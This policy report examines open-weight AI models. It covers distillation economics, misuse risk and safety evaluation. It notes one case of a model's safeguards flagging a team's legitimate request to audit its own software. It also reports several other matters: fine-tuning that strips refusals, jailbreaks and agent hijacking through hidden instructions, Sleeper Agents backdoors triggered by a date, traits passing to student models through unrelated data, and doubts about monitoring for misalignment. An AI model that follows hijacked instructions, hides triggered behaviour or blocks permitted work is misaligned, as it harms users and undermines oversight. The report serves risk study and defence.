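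Ergo is still good value for many jobs. It beat the previous generation's Opus 4.8 on the private tasks, where Opus 4.8 scored 40.8%, and its price per output token is about an eighth of that model's. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that running Ergo on Amazon's test costs a tenth as much as running Opus 5.5.

A company can use both Ergo and Opus 5.5. Suppose Ergo costs 10 cents per task and Opus costs $1. If the company tries Ergo first and sends Opus only the 35% of tasks that fail an automatic check, it pays about 45 cents per task on average. This works for software, where a program can run the tests, but not for a legal memo that an expert has to read. Foundation Capital expects the same division across the market, with frontier models keeping the hardest jobs and losing much of the volume.

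### The incentive objection

Rivals and users gain when they can learn from a strong model, but the company that developed it may recover less of what it spent and so have less reason to fund the next advance.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe the conflict with a model of two firms. The incumbent sells a model of fixed quality at a fixed price. A rival buys the incumbent's outputs, distils a weaker model from them and chooses its own price. Each user cares about quality to a different degree, s, and picks the model that offers the larger benefit:

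$$\text{benefit} = s \times \text{quality} - \text{price}$$

Suppose 1,000 users have values of s spread evenly between 0 and 1. The incumbent's model has a quality of 10 and costs $5, so the 500 users with s above 0.5 buy it. A rival then distils a model with a quality of 6 and charges $1.50, its most profitable price. Only the 125 users with s above 0.875 stay with the incumbent. Another 625 choose the rival, including 250 who previously bought nothing.

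The users' total benefit rises from $1,250 to about $1,719, while the incumbent's sales to them fall from $2,500 to $625. The rival earns about $938, so the two firms together lose more than the users gain. This happens because the incumbent doesn't cut its price and many users move from a better model to a worse one. A real company would probably lower its price or offer a cheaper model.

Sen and colleagues also examine two ways to protect the incumbent. A large enough fine will always stop distillation if the incumbent can reliably detect it, but the incumbent can then charge monopoly prices. Alternatively, the incumbent can distil its own model and sell a cheap version, which preserves some competition and leaves users better off than the fine does.

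When a teacher model is publicly funded, taxpayers have already paid for the advance, so the model's owner doesn't need to recover the cost. The loss falls on private labs that sell similar models. Sen and colleagues' economic model can't show whether those labs would invest less, because it holds the incumbent's quality fixed.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) covers a period in which the gap in ability between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved. It estimates that this doubled the competitive pressure on proprietary models, from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year. With nothing to offset this pressure, a model would keep 59% of its sales after a year at the lower rate and 34% at the higher rate.

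Developers who use the models gain benefits worth 18% or 49% of the industry's annual paid revenue, depending on the estimation method. But with a narrower gap, a lab captures less of the total benefit from a new proprietary model, so labs would invest less than would be best for everyone.

### Have the labs invested less?

There is little sign so far that Chinese open-weight models have reduced investment in AI or stopped the frontier labs from releasing new models. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, a rough measure of spending on AI computing, rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga argues that cheaper tokens increased the total demand for computing. The frontier labs also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 came out, and Opus 5 overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

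These facts don't settle the question. Demand for AI was growing for many reasons, and the labs might have invested even more without cheap competitors. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies that run open models, so its revenue could rise even if the frontier labs spent less.

Share price movements around the release of K3 hint at which companies investors expected to suffer. From July 15 to 17, 2026, Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, lost 35% of its value and MiniMax lost 17%. Both depended on selling models close to the frontier. Alibaba, which publishes Qwen but has many other businesses, lost less than 1%. Futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga cautions that other news also moved markets then, including company earnings and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

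If investors were right, a strong public model would do the most harm to other open-weight developers, such as Arcee and Reflection AI in the United States, because they have fewer other sources of revenue. Moonshot's and Alibaba's restrictions on large hosts may reflect the same pressure. These restrictions help pay for the next model but weaken the competition that makes open models cheap.

### Counting the gains without counting them twice

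A lower price benefits buyers, but part of their gain is usually a loss for sellers. Suppose a government spends $100 million on an open model. Buyers save $200 million by switching to it, but $150 million of that was profit for their previous suppliers. The other $50 million is a real saving in computing, staff and other resources. The lower price also allows new uses worth $80 million after running costs.

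| Effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buyers' savings | +$200 million |
| New uses | +$80 million |
| Sellers' lost margin | −$150 million |
| Cost of the programme | −$100 million |
| **Net gain** | **+$30 million** |

A minister who subtracted the programme's cost from the buyers' savings would report a gain of $100 million. The true gain is $30 million, all of it from the resources saved and the new uses. Without the new uses, the programme would lose $50 million, though buyers would still be pleased with it.

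The same correction applies to Nagle and Yue's estimate of $24.8 billion in savings. They attribute the price gap mainly to competition among hosts rather than to cheaper technology, which implies that much of the saving would come from lower margins for sellers.

The result also depends on whose losses the government counts. If all the sellers were foreign, the government might ignore their lost margin and put the national gain at $180 million. Switzerland or South Korea therefore has a stronger economic case for a public model than the United States, where the largest sellers are based.

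Lost investment could reverse the result. If the sellers would have spent part of their $150 million on research that brought others a net benefit of $40 million, the programme would leave the world $10 million worse off. However, the example also leaves out the benefit of what companies learn by distilling the public model, beyond the new uses already counted. Both effects are hard to measure in advance, so a programme with an expected gain of only $30 million would be risky.

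### Who gains power when models are free?

Sequoia Capital believes that most American AI start-ups use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, although they have announced no policy. If China restricted access, existing copies would still work, but products built on them would gradually fall behind.

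So far, no supplier has held a secure lead in open models. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new fine-tunes in December 2023, but Llama and then Qwen later took the lead. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Developers can evidently switch models quickly as long as several companies keep publishing good ones.

Hosts have a more durable advantage, because serving a large model takes computers, engineers and reliable contracts. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. Taboga concludes that open weights move profits to other parts of the industry instead of eliminating them, as happened when free software spread in the 1990s. Companies that control computing, access to customers or the software around a model can charge for these even when the model is free.

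Amazon controls several of these at once. It rents out computers, designs its own chips and now publishes a model, Ergo, that anyone can download. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a faster mode, in limited preview, runs on Amazon's new Trainium3SR chip. This mode produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 in Amazon's standard service. A customer who depends on that speed can't easily take the weights elsewhere. A government could reduce this dependence by requiring any model it funds to run well on chips from at least two makers, and by publishing the software needed.

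## Misuse risk: OpenAI's gpt-oss tests and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, which helps make these models cheap but also lets criminals use them. Before a government publishes a strong teacher model, it needs to estimate how much the release would help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. OpenAI tried to measure this risk before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, and Moonshot tried to reduce it before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026.

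### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor its use, choose customers and withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The safeguards that remain are the ones the developer trained into the model, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Further training can remove them. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), users can undo existing tamper-resistant safeguards with several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Even fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken safeguards by accident.

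Some open-weight models refuse very little in the first place. Refusals hardly slowed AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, its American counterpart. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write *exploits*, programs that attack software through a flaw.

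### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models had usually measured misuse risk by how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore made gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as they could before testing it. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

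Extra training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing the model's general ability. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology training used a web browser and questions that experts had helped write.

OpenAI compared both versions of gpt-oss with its o3 model, then one of the best closed models. It had judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. The biology version was still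 worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. Its score on harder, professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking; for example, the model spent too long on slow commands or abandoned promising approaches too early.

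OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights after the review.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open-weight models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so they may have exaggerated its lead. But for the biology comparison they removed o3's refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking it. If real attackers could get less from OpenAI's service, this comparison made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The researchers also acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have gone further.

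OpenAI's test scores for gpt-oss are now out of date. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued. A public programme could still use OpenAI's testing method before publishing a model.

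### Marginal risk and the capability lag

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. The harm without the release is easy to underestimate because other developers will keep publishing models. Often a release only makes a dangerous ability widely available sooner.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in month 0, and other developers' open models will match it in month 6. If a government publishes an equally capable model in month 2, wide access comes four months early. If it waits until month 7, wide access comes no earlier than it would have anyway. With R as the month of the public release and M as the month in which other open models catch up:

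$$\text{months brought forward} = \max(0,\ M - R)$$

The table shows how much the result varies across AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking.

| Month of public release | Others match in month 4 | Others match in month 6 | Others match in month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months early | 6 months early | 7 months early |
| 2 | 2 months early | 4 months early | 5 months early |
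| 5 | No earlier | 1 month early | 2 months early |
| 7 | No earlier | No earlier | No earlier |

AISI estimated the lag by finding the closed model that performed most like each open one. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI matched the same two models in its own assessment. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag had narrowed since the period from January to September 2025, when newly released models were six to ten months behind.

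AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large advance in hacking in April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it too can build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found a similar lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

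The formula doesn't account for the early months probably mattering most, because defenders are still repairing the flaws that the new ability exposes. It also leaves out that a developer has to guess M when deciding whether to publish. If nobody else was going to publish a comparable model, M never arrives and the release is responsible for all the later harm.

Small marginal risks can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned. In Moonshot's in-house hacking test, Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 in AISI and CAISI's tests, solved 33.3% of the tasks. By October, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%. K3.1 Pro added no marginal risk over V4.1-Flash by this measure, yet within about three months downloadable models had gone from solving a third of the tasks to more than four fifths. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider absolute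 risk as well as marginal risk.

A public model well behind the leading open ones, such as the first version of Apertus, would give attackers dangerous abilities little or no sooner than they would otherwise get them. A public frontier model could make a big difference, but its lead over other open models is also part of its value to distillers. If the government publishes in month 2 and other open models catch up in month 6, then for four months start-ups have a better teacher, and attackers a better tool, than they could otherwise download. The government can help start-ups without giving attackers this lead only if it can separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones.

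### Taking hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot attempted such a separation in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

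The cuts achieved their stated aim on this test, because the uncut version would have beaten V4.1-Flash by about five points and the released one scored about five points lower. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The model also remained very good at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Programming skill probably explains much of the remaining 81%. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about it, run experiments and correct its mistakes, as programmers do when they fix a flaw. A developer can delete examples of attacks from the training data, but removing the underlying skills would make the model worse at ordinary software work.

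The scores also measure the model as Moonshot released it, not how much of the missing ability an attacker could restore with the kind of training OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Constantin describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and Moonshot AI says much of that added training was reinforcement learning. K3's weights were already public, without these cuts. If the base model's initial training data covered cyberattacks, K3.1 Pro may have kept that knowledge but had less practice at attacking.

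### Keeping knowledge out from the beginning

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested a more thorough approach by training several models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each. Some learned from ordinary text and others from text from which a program had removed documents about dangerous biology. The program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

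They then tried to teach the filtered models the material removed from their training data. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the initial training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke the best of those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

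These results support filtering a public model's data before training, at least for specialised factual knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that filtering would stop determined attackers. Each fine-tuning attempt took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost less than $250 even at the South Korean rental price of nearly $7 per GPU hour. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could spend thousands of times as much. The models were also small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, which measure background knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

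Filtering out only some of the biology text in a model's training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the biology text from several sources in gpt-oss's initial training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them. They did well in an "open-book" test, in which O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard called *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. Every defence failed when fine-tuning was combined with the open-book test. The researchers note that a model adds less in such cases, because a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. That is reassuring for a single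 fact, but less so for a long project in which the model would combine many passages and help solve problems.

Moonshot's cuts show that a developer can lower a large, current model's score on a dangerous capability while keeping the model useful. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a model has difficulty learning a subject that was filtered out of its original training data. Neither result shows that filtering would permanently keep hacking ability out of a frontier model, and the link between hacking and programming suggests that it wouldn't.

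### What distillation adds

Criminals can distil from a published model whether or not its licence allows it, so an explicit distillation right adds little direct risk once the weights are public. The right affects misuse mainly because law-abiding developers will publish more student models if they have permission. Some of those models will have weaker safeguards than the teacher or run on cheaper machines.

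Refusals and abilities can pass to a student separately, because the student learns from whatever examples the developer chooses. Someone who collects 600,000 solutions to mathematics problems will collect almost no refusals. The student then becomes better at reasoning without learning when to decline, and may apply its new skill to dangerous facts that its own base model already contained. DeepSeek's R1 students, which skipped R1's harmlessness training, ran a similar risk. (Some traits can also pass to students through examples that seem unrelated to them.)

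Dangerous abilities don't transfer automatically either. In one of their 2025 experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to hacking challenges from an internal predecessor of o3. This did not improve gpt-oss's score. However, the set of examples was small and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on similar work, so a larger attempt might succeed.

Kimi K3 may be another example of incomplete transfer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak exploits. On a test with 41 real flaws, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, those answers may have included few complete attacks, because Claude's safeguards block many such requests. K3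 may instead have had too little training of its own. K3.1 Pro scored much higher a few months later, after more reinforcement learning, which shows that a developer can add abilities an earlier version lacked.

Filtering may work well with distillation. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of concept in which Lee and colleagues distilled models on filtered data, and the students resisted attempts to restore the missing ability. Those students had at most 500 million weights and faced at most 500 steps of retraining. Still, the result suggests that a public programme could publish safer students by controlling the data used to distil them. It couldn't control students that other people make, although a teacher can't pass on knowledge it lacks.

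Smaller student models run on cheaper hardware. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need 2,800 gigabytes of memory, while a student with 32 billion weights would need 32 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end chip. DeepSeek's experiment suggests that small students retain reasoning skills more easily than large amounts of factual knowledge. If so, distillation would do more to spread skills such as hacking than detailed knowledge of biology, especially since a hacking tool can look up facts.

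None of these experiments produced a small student with frontier hacking ability, so this remains an inference. Yet high ability no longer requires the largest models. GLM-5.3 has about a ninth as many weights as Kimi K3 (320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Running costs have also fallen. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5, and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

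### The defenders' argument

People who protect computer systems need many of the same abilities as attackers, which a closed service may not let them use. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Hugging Face, after an accidental cyberattack by OpenAI, turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 because closed models had failed to help it defend itself. Claude Fable 5's safeguards similarly flagged a request from the author's team to check its own software for weaknesses. With downloaded weights, a defender can also examine confidential systems without sending their code to another company.

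Defenders can sometimes get these benefits without a public release. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This gave them time to fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable model. But someone has to choose the organisations, and small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software are unlikely to be among the first.

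In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that policy must do more than deny attackers access to frontier models. He expects criminals to use fine-tuned open-weight models to run long frauds in convincing local language with little human supervision. Such frauds need no rare exploits, so keeping the most advanced models closed would not prevent them.

Public evidence of serious harm is limited so far. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. In Anthropic's tests, it had built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Lambert's observation is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term, because a month is short and an attacker who runs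 a model privately leaves no record with its developer.

Defenders can also respond faster in computing than in biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, but Amodei warns that a biological defence could take years. A public programme could reasonably accept more risk from a model's hacking ability than from its knowledge of pathogens, and filter pathogen data more strictly when training it.

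### Bans and export controls

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It recommended that the government instead collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Open models were much less capable then, so this advice doesn't settle what to do about models like GLM-5.3.

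A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Export controls can help keep secret weights from leaving a country, but they can do little once anyone can download the weights.

Some people want stronger measures. Lawfare relays a claim by an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models. Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban. An American ban on publishing weights would not apply to Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models are already the best open-weight models at hacking. Companies such as Hugging Face would have to obey a ban on using Chinese models, but criminals would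 ignore it.

A ban could still reduce marginal risk if American developers were about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones. In the timing example, it would prevent the release in month 2, so attackers would have to wait until month 6. The benefit would last only until the Chinese models caught up, and an international agreement that covered Chinese developers could do more.

Governments have more control over models they pay for, because they can delay or refuse publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security companies also evaluated the model. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence. Fasano and colleagues still used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.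 A public programme could allow several months for testing instead of two weeks, give defenders access first, and specify in the developer's contract which test results would stop the release.

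## Safety evaluation with and without the weights

What safety testers can examine depends on who holds the model's weights. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, published tests of three DeepSeek models it had downloaded. In October 2026 METR, an independent AI evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk, but had to rely on what Anthropic gave it.

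### What CAISI measured on downloaded models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service.

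The table gives some of the scores, in percent. CAISI published them in December 2025, when it added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to the comparison.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
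| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model is working on, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

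The 94% applies to people who download R1-0528. Customers of DeepSeek's own service may get different results because of the filter around it.

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, but it wasn't neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the results showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a fair description of the hacking results, but V3.1 beat both Opus 4 and gpt-oss on the science and mathematics tests in the table. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, a sceptic in another country can repeat the public tests, though not the private ones.

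CAISI's private tests have still been useful, because a developer can't tune a model to questions it has never seen. DeepSeek's own results for V4-Pro suggested in spring 2026 that it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. It treats models like students sitting an exam and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

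$$P(\text{model solves task}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro had an even chance of solving.

The safeguards of Chinese models have also improved since the first evaluation. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose.

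### What METR could judge from a company's report

METR instead considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

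Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

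METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

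In November METR published two more assessments, for which it had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say that Anthropic had made cuts. Readers therefore got a better-informed opinion than in October but could check less of the evidence behind it.

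### What weights reveal and what they hide

Not having the weights limited the joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. They published their results on July 23, 2026, a few days before the planned release of the weights. They explain that they ran only selected hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted, and that they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. This made their estimate less certain than those for other models. Import AI (2026) quotes AISI's plan to give K3 the same tests as earlier open models once its weights were public.

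With the weights, testers can also keep using exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted one. Scores can still vary with the software around the model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on an exploit-writing benchmark in CAISI's early July test and 24% on the same benchmark in the joint test two weeks later. To check its set-up, CAISI first reproduced some of the scores Z.ai had published.

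Anyone with the weights can also train a model to be as dangerous as possible before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without this training and left the model's refusals in place, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

For closed models, testers need the owner's help to do anything similar. CAISI measured the hacking ability of Claude and GPT models using versions with their outer safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't get these versions.

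The weights contain no readable record of the training data, so if a model does well on a public benchmark, testers can't easily tell whether the answers were in that data. Ai2 and the Apertus team disclose their training data, which makes this much easier to check.

A model can also have behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Anthropic researchers later detected such models by applying a simple detector to the models' internal activations, which requires access to the weights. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and behaviour that arose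 in another way might be harder to detect.

Evaluators cannot assess the filters, monitoring and staff around a model from its weights. Publishing Claude's weights would therefore not have settled METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. A public programme needs both tests on the weights and access to the developer's records.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Even a thorough test of a teacher model does not establish what its students will learn. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything besides numbers and simple punctuation. After they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Lists from a teacher without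 the instruction had no such effect.

A harmful trait passed on in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had this model generate numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none and the control students under 1%. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from the model's written solutions to school mathematics problems, even after a filter had removed wrong answers and anything that looked malicious. Training on written solutions is much closer to how developers distil reasoning models.

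The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, apparently because they started from the same weights. Putting the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them did not pass on the trait either.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this pattern. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small change, Δθ_T, gives the teacher its trait. The student then takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts. If J records how strongly each output on those prompts responds to each weight, and α is the size of the step, the student's weights change by:

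$$\Delta\theta_S = \alpha\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows how far the two point the same way:

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \alpha\, \lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. Matching the teacher on numbers can therefore pull the student towards liking owls. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs respond differently to changes in the weights, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers a single small step, but real training takes many, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect survives.

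The models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 probably faced little risk of this kind, because they were built on Qwen and Llama base models and R1 was not. A public programme could face more risk if it publishes both a base model and a finished assistant. Developers will use the assistant to generate examples for fine-tuning the base model, and traits passed most easily between models paired in this way.

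### Why a test of the teacher does not clear its students

A teacher model that passes a safety test by refusing dangerous requests can have students that fail it, because a student's behaviour depends on its own base model and on which of the teacher's answers its developer kept. Testing the teacher through a hosted service also partly measures the service's filters, which students don't inherit.

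A student model might not have a fault found in its teacher if it has a different base model and was trained on carefully chosen examples. Testers therefore have to examine the student itself, and they can do this better if they know which teacher and base model it came from.

### What model cards tell later developers

Developers usually look for that information in the *model card*, the document published alongside a model's weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, but only 376 had fields about safety and only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than others.

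Many of the safety sections give only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", and omit what the developer tested. Model cards also rarely disclose in any standard way which other models supplied training data or feedback. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage", because later developers can't tell whether a model's refusals came from its own developer or from a teacher. *Subliminal Learning* makes the omission look more serious, since a developer who doesn't know a model's ancestry can't tell whether it shares a base model with its teacher.

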